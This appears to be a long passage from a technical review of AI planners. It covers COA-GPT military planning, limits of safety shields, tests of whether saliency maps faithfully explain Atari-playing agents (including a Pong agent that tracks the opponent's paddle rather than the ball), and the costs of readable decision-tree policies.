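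The researchers tested it in a military scenario built in StarCraft II. They generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement learning planners, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Two rounds of feedback raised the scores further and made them more consistent, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert. It lost more of its own units than the other methods, probably because it gave each unit a single order at the start while the others could react throughout.

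Every plan received the same two instructions as feedback, so the test shows that the system can carry out a correction but not that commanders would think of good ones. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far out of date. In July 2026, the U.S. Army described COA-GPT as an experimental testbed and announced its use in a large exercise in California, in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Users can now also show what they want by drawing on a shared map. The announcement gives no measurements of plan quality. Park, Shim and Kim note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any such system is.

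Bagci and colleagues point out that COA-GPT doesn't test how likely its plans are to break a stated limit. The two approaches could be combined. A mission in CONCORD's simulator takes three to four seconds, so 59 runs of a revised plan would take at most about four minutes. The officer would have to avoid revising repeatedly until a plan passed by luck.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

These limits cover only the harms that someone thought of. For example, the reward for PPO without limits didn't mention closed airspace. Routes through it earned slightly more reward than the open routes the planners found, and entering it accounted for 1,000 of the planner's 1,325 violations. The other methods had a rule against entering closed airspace, but nothing in them would have discouraged a harm that the researchers had forgotten.

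Könighofer and colleagues accept that the same objection applies to shields, because a shield's guarantees hold only relative to the model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, or a camera system misclassifies an obstacle as open road, the shield can't prevent a resulting accident.

A person who reviews each plan can catch some of these omissions. An officer can reject a route through a crowded market even if no rule mentions markets, and can then add a rule that does. But the officer has to notice the problem, and a person can't review each plan when the planner acts many times a second.

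A limit against a wrong goal is even harder to write down. If the convoy planner has learned to drive north instead of to the depot, a shield will keep it off dangerous bridges but won't stop it from heading north. As long as the depot is also in the north, the officer sees only sensible routes that break no rule. Only testing the planner on other maps or looking inside the network could reveal the problem in advance.

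## Do explanations of pixel-based policies show what the policy uses?

Suppose the convoy planner that has learned to drive north plans from an image of the map. An engineer who wants to catch the mistake before the depot moves could make a saliency map, which might highlight the area around the depot at the top of the image. A planner that uses the depot's position could produce this result, but so could one that uses the northern edge of the map, because the depot is next to that edge.

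Researchers disagree about how much such a map reveals about a policy that acts on pixels. Most of the evidence comes from Atari games, which researchers can change to see what the policy does.

### Why raw input is hard to explain

Agents that play Atari games usually receive the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. These 28,224 numbers carry no labels, so anyone who looks at a saliency map has to decide what the highlighted pixels represent.

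Several concepts can share the same pixels. A heatmap that highlights the ball in Pong may mean that the policy uses the ball's height, its distance from the paddle, or whether it is about to leave the screen. These lead to different behaviour in a new situation, but the heatmap looks the same. Atari's fixed scenes add to the problem. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) points out that when a network treats two Atari frames as similar, researchers can't tell whether it has learned a shared meaning or the pixels are just alike.

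Many saliency methods also show the network images that never occur in the game. A blurred ball never appears in Pong, for example, so the network never had to learn how to respond to one. Its output for such an image may be poor evidence of how it treats real frames. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen make this objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

An action may also depend on earlier frames. A network with memory can act on something that appeared several seconds ago, and blurring the latest frame does not change that memory.

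Finally, people understand a game as objects that act on each other, so they tend to assume that the network also treats a hot patch as an object, and that several hot patches together show a strategy. Atrey and colleagues collected examples of such interpretations. When the heat in a racing game moved from the cars to the counter of cars still to pass, one paper said that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another said that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had misunderstood a diver as an enemy. The claim about Seaquest is hard to disprove by experiment because nobody has said what "misunderstood" would mean for a network.

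### How often researchers tested their maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents that were based on such maps. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 had any further evidence.

Two of those three claims were about memorised play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers put an extra pellet next to a path the agent knew from training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had before, and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air. The researchers who made this claim watched the agent play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

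All three claims held up, but three tests are too few to estimate how many of the other 43 are true. The practice has continued since. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps for agents that see images and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for an analysis of how far to trust the maps.

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose that every claim state which concepts are hot, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. For Breakout, a claim might be that the bricks are hot because the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. A researcher can then change the bricks and see whether the rest of the claim still holds.

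### Changing the game instead of the pixels

A deliberate change made to see its effect is called an intervention. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions on a game by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the board |
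| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

Blurring the patch of the image that contains the ball is a distortion, because it changes the picture but not the ball's position in the game. A fat-hand intervention changes more than the researcher intended. For example, if a researcher moves the player to test whether the policy avoids a nearby enemy, the player's distance to everything else changes too, and any of those distances could explain the new behaviour.

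To test claims about concepts, the useful interventions are those that preserve semantics. Mirroring a tunnel, for example, still leaves a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the state directly. The game then renders the frame from that state, so every test image is one the game could produce.

### The Breakout tunnel

The claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels is one of the best-known explanations of a game-playing network. The gap in the bricks was highly salient in the frame that Atrey and colleagues started from, much like the far left of the wall in Greydanus and colleagues' saliency maps.

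At least two rules could produce this picture. The agent may have learned to look for tunnels, or it may have learned that a certain part of the screen matters, perhaps because its own tunnels always appeared there. If the wall is mirrored, the heat should move with the tunnel under the first rule but not under the second.

The researchers mirrored the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together, which preserves their relative positions. The heat didn't follow the tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways instead, the heat on the tunnel weakened as the bricks moved left and strengthened as they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they repeated this test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the heat still depended on where the tunnel was.

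This is good evidence against a general rule about tunnels, but weaker evidence about how the agent plays, because the researchers measured the heat on the map and not where the ball went. The agent might still aim at a mirrored tunnel without the map showing it, which would be a failure of the map. Either way, a viewer who concluded from the original picture that the agent aims at tunnels was reading too much into it. The test also covered only one trained agent.

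### Score and enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player has to cover all the passages of a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could have learned to use the score as a clock to determine which move comes next.

They changed the displayed number in four ways:

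- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

Each change affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, and scrambling the numbers clearly hurt its performance. Yet the heat on the score stayed almost the same. For maps made by masking objects, the change in heat correlated only weakly with the change in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The main text reports that these correlations are insignificant for all but one of the changes, but the appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four.

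The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent. But it didn't show what the agent used the score for, or when a wrong score would get the agent killed.

The second test was about whether enemies get hotter as they come closer, as they seemed to. With object maps, 1,000 frames of play showed no consistent link between heat and distance, so a simple plot would have been enough to reject the idea. With blur maps, nearer enemies were slightly hotter in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but the link almost disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions. The heat may have come from something else that tends to happen when enemies are near, such as the player being in a certain part of the board.

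### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues give the clearest example of a misleading saliency map. Their pixel-based Pong agent won by an average of 16.4 points, on a scale from −21 to 21. Human players average 14.6 and random play averages −20.7. Saliency maps of such agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents used everything important in the game.

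The problem was discovered in the readable agent that Delfosse and colleagues later repaired. The agent's decision tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers recorded positions over 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle may even be the better guide because, unlike the ball, it doesn't flicker.

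To test whether the pixel agents used the same shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents fell to the level of random play and usually couldn't return the ball, though this change should hardly affect an agent that follows the ball.

Hiding the opponent produces frames that never occur in the game, and a network may fail on those even if it doesn't rely on the opponent. A second version of the test keeps every object on the screen but holds the opponent still while the ball moves toward the agent. Suppose the opponent has stopped near the top, the ball is coming in near the bottom, and the agent's paddle is in the middle. An agent that follows the ball moves down, while one that follows the opponent moves up and misses.

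*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), which Delfosse also worked on, reports scores for this version. Two agents went from winning easily to losing badly, even though the opponent had become lazier. The score fell from 18 to −15 for an agent trained with PPO, and from 19 to −15 for one trained with DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network.

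The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important. They misled viewers because they also highlighted the ball, so viewers could assume that the agent was following the ball while also tracking its opponent. Greydanus and colleagues, whose own Pong maps barely marked the ball, had suspected that their agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. They were studying a different agent, but their suspicion was close to right for this one.

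### Agents on simplified games

To see how common such failures are, Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. It works by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance, so a drop in score can't simply mean that the task became harder. These are some of the results for agents trained on the original games:

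| Game | Change | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing | Player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | All bricks are red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

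IMPALA is a training method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, and its agents here also had a more complex network. In Pong, the IMPALA agent scored lower in the original game, but its performance hardly dropped after the change. Choosing between the agents by their original scores alone would therefore have favored the one with the shortcut.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score $R$ of random play from the agent's score $M$ and calculate the relative change:

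$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

If random play scores about −21 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent's advantage over it shrinks by 85%, from 39 points to 6. The IMPALA agent's advantage shrinks by only 10%. But IMPALA agents lost more than half of their advantage in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people, and the other pixel-based methods did worse.

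In that trial, each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation. The study reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, which the agents didn't get. But practice can hardly explain the whole gap between people who improved and agents that lost nearly all their performance.

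Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their results show that an agent can score highly without having learned the task as people understand it, but they don't show which cue each agent relied on. In Boxing, the agent may have located itself by its brightness, or the unfamiliar colour may have disrupted the network more generally. In Kangaroo, the agents no longer had any monkeys to punch for points, which suggests that they had learned the wrong goal rather than misread the screen. Pong is the only one of these games where a readable policy, a measured correlation and two changes to the game all point to the same shortcut.

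Giving agents a list of objects only partly solves the problem. New colours hardly affected these agents, but most changes to how a game plays still caused large drops in performance.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this. Atrey and colleagues still recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses to test with other experiments. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can work.

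They add up the heat on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, average it over a fixed set of 50 frames, and compare many agents, rather than interpreting single pictures. In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the heat was on the bricks for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C, a related algorithm. The good agents had similar scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

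This led to a prediction, which was that changing the bricks should harm the first two kinds of agent more. The researchers recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

It came close to −1, an almost total failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, and stayed near 0 for PPO and A2C. As a control, recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks did not hurt any agent's performance. Three other saliency methods identified the same agents as relying on the bricks.

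The researchers did something similar with a version of Pong that had a second, worthless ball. The heat maps for agents trained on it still showed some heat on that ball. When the agents could go for either ball, they sometimes chose the worthless one, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

This is the best evidence that saliency maps can reveal something true about a pixel-based policy. Beylier and colleagues say that the experiment, not the heat alone, has to establish that a policy uses an object. The amount of heat is also hard to interpret. With 20% of the heat on the bricks, the policy showed no measurable dependence on their colour, and nobody knows at what share the dependence begins.

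The result also doesn't carry over to every DQN agent. Blüml and colleagues tested one that scored 123 in ordinary Breakout and 144 when all the bricks were red. The training and the colours may have differed between the studies. An engineer therefore has to test the agent that will be used, rather than rely on a result for another agent trained with the same algorithm.

### Scores for faithfulness

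Other researchers have tried to measure faithfulness directly. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they usually remove the parts of the input that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. They treat a larger drop as a sign that the explanation is more faithful.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, a paper from the 2025 IJCAI conference, built a method called VisionMask around this idea. Instead of blurring patches one at a time, it trains a second network to draw the map. For each action $a$, this network produces a mask $m_a$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The program keeps the marked pixels of the frame $s$ and replaces the rest with the game's background $r$:

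$$s_a = s \odot m_a + r \odot (1 - m_a)$$

The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then receives the masked frame. Training rewards small masks whose marked pixels alone make the agent choose action $a$ and whose remaining pixels lead it to favor no action.

Zuo and colleagues score the maps in three ways. Accuracy is how often the agent chooses the same action when it sees only the marked pixels. For deletion, they remove pixels from the frame, hottest first, and track the probability of the original action. A good map makes it fall quickly, so a low score is better. For insertion they add the pixels back in the same order, and a high score is better. These are the results for VisionMask and for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, in per cent:

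| Environment | Accuracy, VisionMask | Accuracy, blur | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, blur | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 56.4 | 67.6 | 20.2 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 27.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 44.6 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 34.3 | 7.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 46.1 | 17.0 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 14.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 75.2 | 14.2 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
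| Highway driving | 98.1 | 92.7 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 25.8 | 24.7 |

VisionMask is much more accurate than the blur map in the first four games, but the comparison is tilted in its favour. It is trained to do almost exactly what the accuracy score measures, while the blur map was not designed to be used as a mask. VisionMask's accuracy was only 1 to 9 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method that also learns its masks. A method can also score well without explaining anything, since RISE reached between 80% and 93% accuracy while highlighting nearly the whole image.

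In a survey of 63 participants, more than 89% found VisionMask's maps helpful. This doesn't mean the maps show what the policy uses, since the Pong maps had looked helpful too.

### Would these scores have caught the Pong shortcut?

Pong was not among the six environments, but a hypothetical Pong agent shows roughly how the three scores would behave. The agent always moves towards the height of the opponent's paddle and never uses the ball. One map marks the two paddles, and another also marks the ball. The agent chooses the same action from either set of pixels, so both maps have an accuracy of 100%. If both also rank the opponent's paddle highest, their deletion and insertion scores will be nearly identical. Only the first map would make a viewer suspect that the agent ignores the ball, but none of the three scores would clearly favour that map.

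The limit on the mask's size wouldn't help much either. The setting that worked best for Zuo and colleagues allows a mask to cover about a tenth of the image, while the paddles and ball in Pong together cover less than a hundredth. The mask would have plenty of room for the ball, and could include it or leave it out more or less by chance.

The more general method of removing everything critical has the same weakness. Removing the ball and both paddles would ruin the agent's play, so a map that marked all three would count as highly faithful.

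The same tools could have exposed the shortcut by erasing one object at a time. Zuo and colleagues also erase single objects that their maps highlight. In Super Mario Bros, erasing a piranha plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. If someone had erased only the ball in Pong, the imaginary agent would have kept playing the same way. The test takes little work, but people would only think of running it if they already doubted that the agent follows the ball.

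Even a perfect score would show an operator only that the map matches the network on frames like those in the test set. The Pong agents failed because a change to the game broke the correlation between the opponent and the ball, and scores computed on ordinary frames don't measure what happens after such a change.

### A test that would settle the matter

Two explanations of a policy can be told apart only in situations where they predict different actions. For Pong there are four kinds of situation, depending on whether the ball and the opponent are above or below the agent's paddle:

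| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Action if it follows the ball | Action if it follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | Up | Up |
| Below | Below | Down | Down |
| Above | Below | Up | Down |
| Below | Above | Down | Up |

Ordinary play consists almost entirely of the cases in the first two rows, so no amount of it can answer the question. A researcher would have to create the last two cases by setting the game's state and rendering the frames from it, then record which way the agent moves. Recording only the heat map would not be enough, as the Breakout test showed. A control change of similar size, such as recolouring the score display, would show whether any unfamiliar change disrupts the agent's behaviour. Since agents trained in the same way can differ, the test should cover several.

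If the agent moves with the opponent in the last two rows, the shortcut explains its choices. If it moves with the ball, the ordinary explanation is right. If it does neither consistently, both explanations are incomplete. The equivalent test for the convoy planner is a map with the depot in the south. These tests can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of, and they need an editable simulator, which exists for games but is harder to build for a planner that works from real camera images.

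Judging an explanation method, rather than one claim about one agent, requires a system whose workings are already known. One way is to add a feature to the game and check that the method finds it, as Greydanus and colleagues did once with their maps. However, a feature added on purpose may be easier to find than a shortcut that arose unnoticed.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing explanations on the games console itself. Its wiring is known, so an explanation of how it works can be marked right or wrong. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 as a program that gradient-based methods can analyse, and its memory and screen exactly match those of a reference version on all 64 games they tried. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the cannon, but an ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is exactly zero, so a saliency method that relied on it would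 show the joystick having no effect on the picture. With a corrected gradient, all of the measured effect fell on the cannon.

This gives researchers a known answer for the console but not for a policy that plays on it. Maier and colleagues haven't yet used their system to compare explanation methods, and they still plan to extend it to trained agents.

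## What does a readable planner cost, and who supplies its concepts?

A readable agent revealed the Pong shortcut that saliency maps had hidden, which is a good argument for building planners from named concepts. People who build such planners say this sacrifices little performance. Critics answer that the comparison leaves out the hard part, turning pixels into concepts, since a decision tree that receives "vertical distance to the ball: −20" needs something else to find the ball first.

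Neural program policies have the same problem, because someone has to supply what the OBSERVE line takes as given, such as the threat on each road.

### Nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained their SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based networks on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames each and with three random seeds. The average scores were:

| Game | Guided tree | Unguided object agent | Pixel network | Human |
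|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

"Guided" means the researchers removed concepts they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards. The unguided agents also act on object lists but appear to be networks rather than trees.

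The guided tree beat the pixel network in seven games, but the comparison favours the tree. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the tree received extra rewards that the pixel network did not. The pixel networks also seem to have been weak. On an older version of the games and with a different training setup, they scored 10,433 in Asterix, twice the tree's score, and 13,297 in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues report no tree scores under those conditions.

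The clearest loss in performance is in Boxing. The paper says SCoBots do at least as well as pixel networks in every game, but in Boxing only the unguided agent does.

### Objects from the game's memory

All of these object agents worked from OCAtari's nearly perfect object lists. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues removed each object 5% of the time and shifted positions by random errors of about 3 pixels. Networks trained on these noisy lists did about as well as those trained without the noise in every game except Kangaroo.

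This is encouraging, but the test used networks. Noise may affect a tree more, because a tree compares single numbers with fixed thresholds. Suppose a rule moves the paddle up when its distance from the ball is below −5, and the true distance is −8. With errors of this size in both positions, the rule would fail to move the paddle up about a quarter of the time.

Real detectors also make mistakes that aren't random. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a detector that learned to find objects without labels. In Skiing, it classified many trees on the slope as the player. They considered it unsuitable for training an agent on that game, and tested complete agents only on Pong and Boxing. They also turned the networks into sets of if-then rules instead of decision trees. The scores below are for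 the setup in which rules and learned detection worked best together:

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

These results separate the performance lost by using readable rules from the performance lost in obtaining concepts. In Boxing, replacing the network with rules lowered the score by only 2 points when the objects were correct, while giving the network detected objects lowered it by 28, so the critics are right about this game. In Pong, the rules lowered the score more than the detector did, and the complete agent came within 2 points of the pixel network. However, this result is fragile. Grandien and colleagues tried four setups for rules with detected objects, and the other three scored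 between −8 and −3. Each score is an average over only five games.

### Choosing the concepts

Even with perfect detection, someone has to decide which concepts the planner receives. This choice probably lowered the score of Delfosse and colleagues' guided Boxing tree, which was 69. Using true objects, Grandien and colleagues' rules for Boxing scored a similar 67 with a shortened list of concepts, but 91 with the full list. In Pong, shortening the list raised the score from 5 to 15.

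Leaving the list long also slows training. Guided SCoBots trained for about 7.5 hours on average, compared with almost 11 for the pixel networks. Unguided agents took 12.5 hours on average and 25 in Seaquest, which has many objects and therefore many pairs to measure. None of these times includes training a detector.

Trees depend more than networks on being given the relations between objects. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and gave agents only the objects' own properties, the networks did clearly worse in one game and the trees did in six. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree tests one number at a time. On a field 160 pixels high, a tree needs only one test to decide whether the ball is above the paddle if it is given the difference between their heights. With just the two heights, it could use 15 tests to sort the ball into 16 bands and then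 test the paddle's height once in each band, for a total of 31 tests. It could still be wrong when the heights differ by up to 5 pixels.

### Hiding everything except the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, criticise object lists more generally. One of them, Delfosse, also worked on SCoBots. An expert has to decide in advance how many objects there can be, what kinds, and which properties count. A long list adds noise and gives the agent more shortcuts, while a short one may leave out something essential, such as the colour that shows whether a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is dangerous.

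The fixed number of places also limits how many objects a planner can receive as input. SCoBots fill the places with objects in order of their distance from a key object, such as the player. They drop any objects that don't fit and fill empty places with zeros. A convoy planner with places for three enemy positions would never receive a fourth.

Blüml and colleagues propose a compromise called OCCAM. It keeps the image but blacks out everything except the objects, and an ordinary network learns from what remains. They tested four versions:

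- **Object masks** keep each object's appearance.
- **Binary masks** replace each object with a white box.
- **Class masks** give each kind of object its own shade.
- **Planes** put each kind of object in a separate image.

The agents trained on the original games for 40 million frames, with three seeds, and then played altered versions without further training:

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list |
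|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
| Boxing, new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, all cars stop | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |

The Pong results are the most relevant to the dispute. The agent with the object list lost every point once the opponent stopped moving, while the masked agents still won on average. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent can avoid the shortcut without a symbolic list. They suggest that this type of network favours nearby features, and the ball touches the paddle. But scores for binary masks ranged from −2 to 20, so some training runs may have learned the shortcut anyway. Blüml and colleagues' object list also included the opponent, which Delfosse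 and colleagues had removed to repair their own agent.

Lists also lost information in ordinary play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the list agent scored 1,697, the pixel agent 3,174 and the agent with planes 7,188. The masks in the planes hide the maze too, so its absence can't fully explain the list agent's lower score. Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to the spatial arrangement of the objects, which an image preserves and a list makes harder to use.

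Masking can also remove important information without affecting the score at first. In River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, the masks hide the riverbanks. The masked agents scored about 8,000, slightly more than the pixel agent, apparently because they had memorized the river's course. On a straight river, their scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the pixel agent, which could see the banks, still scored 6,689.

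OCCAM therefore offers some of the robustness that people hope to get from readable planners, but its policy is still a network that nobody can read. It also still needs a source of concepts, and Blüml and colleagues also took the objects for their masks from OCAtari. Object and binary masks need only a box around each object, which is easier to obtain than a full list of properties.

### Concepts without an expert

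One way to avoid the labour is to let a network find its own concepts. *Prism* (2026) trains an ordinary agent, sorts the situations it meets into $K$ clusters, and then trains a second policy that receives only the number of the nearest cluster:

$$c = \arg\min_k \lVert f(o) - \mu_k \rVert$$

Here $f(o)$ is the network's description of the observation $o$, and $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$. Clustering needs no labels, but someone must work out what the situations in a cluster have in common before "the agent moved there because this is situation 17" explains anything.

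The trees in *ReShap* (2026) also have a readable form, but their content is not always readable. For Lunar Lander, they test position, speed and whether a leg touches the ground. For Atari games, they test 16 unnamed features from a network, so a person can follow every branch without knowing what the tests measure.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, could supply the names. *LICORICE* (2024) trains a readable agent from a small number of human labels, and in initial experiments a vision-language model replaced the human labeller in some environments. These models have improved a lot since then, so the cost of labelling everyday objects should keep falling. But the convoy planner needs concepts like "threat on each road", which may not be visible in an image.

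*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to pick out the objects mentioned in a robot's written instructions. It treats the model's output as unreliable, so it doesn't feed that output to the policy. The robot learns to reproduce these concepts as an extra task and earns a reward for doing so accurately, which draws it towards the relevant objects. A real robot arm succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task. Keeping the vision model's output out of the policy's input protects the robot from that model's mistakes, but it also means the concepts don't determine the robot's decisions and so can't faithfully explain them.

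### How small a tree has to be

Good concepts don't help much if the policy built on them is too large to read. Grandien and colleagues admit that their rule sets are hard to interpret. The sets contain many rules with long conditions, and when rules that recommend different actions apply at once, a vote decides the action.

According to *SPOT* (2025), a tree of limited size is understandable because a person can follow it by hand from a situation to an action, and because each test makes sense by itself. A large tree makes it much harder to predict the planner's behavior than to check a single decision. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, each decision takes ten tests, which an officer could check in a minute. The whole policy has 1,023 tests, too many for anyone to keep in mind when predicting what the planner will do on a new map.

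In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured how using smaller trees affects performance. They copied networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves for ten control tasks. In most tasks the trees did about as well as the networks, and in one version of Lunar Lander they did better. But for two simulated walking and running robots, the trees got only 46% and 56% of the networks' reward, probably because they had too few leaves.

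They then shrank the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, removes the least visited parts and plays again. It accepts the smaller tree if its reward is at least

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the reward before this step, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is the lowest reward allowed overall. $\Gamma$ is the original reward minus $\Delta$, and stops the requirement from rising when pruning happens to improve the tree. If the original tree earns 200, with $\Delta = 10$ and $\Phi = 140$, the first smaller tree must earn 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn 182.

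In the version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, selected steps looked like this:

| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 121 | 137 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

A tree with 32 leaves, small enough to print on one page, kept most of the performance. Rewards varied widely between games, so the dip in reward at 121 leaves may be partly due to chance. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, six leaves were enough, although the tree grew far larger when allowed to.

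Removing rarely visited branches is risky because a branch that handles emergencies is also rarely visited. If no emergency comes up in the test games, removing that branch won't lower the reward. VIPER, by contrast, gives extra weight to situations where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

Searching directly for a small tree may also work better than copying a network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) compares a program that searches for a shallow tree that performs well with one that turns a finished policy into a tree. On several problems, the search found trees with the best possible value and between a half and a sixteenth as many tests. On two others its trees were larger, and it doesn't scale as well to large problems. A plausible reason for the smaller trees is that they can follow a simpler policy instead of reproducing every choice of an existing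 one.

Published trees can also be smaller than the trees that were scored. *ReShap* cuts its printed trees to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves, but reports scores for the full trees. The printed tree is therefore only an explanation of the policy, separate from the policy itself.

### Separating the costs

A fair comparison would extend what Grandien and colleagues did in two games. Researchers would train a network on pixels, a network on true objects, a network on detected objects, and small decision trees on both kinds of object list. They would limit the trees' size before training, for example to 32 leaves. All agents would get the same number of frames and the same extra rewards, and researchers would record the hours people spent choosing concepts, labelling images and writing program skeletons. They would test every agent on both the original and altered games,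 with enough seeds to tell whether a poor result was due to the method or to chance.

If small trees using detected objects scored nearly as well as the pixel networks in most games, the builders of readable planners would be right. If scores fell mainly when detected objects replaced true ones, the critics would be right, though better vision models might solve the problem. Better vision would not help if scores fell mainly when trees replaced networks.

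The comparison should also include a task that requires long plans, because most of these Atari games mainly reward quick reactions. Sokoban would suit this well. A readable policy and a network could both be given the same symbolic grid, so if the readable policy did worse, the detector could not be the cause.

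## Do explanations help people predict and correct a planner?

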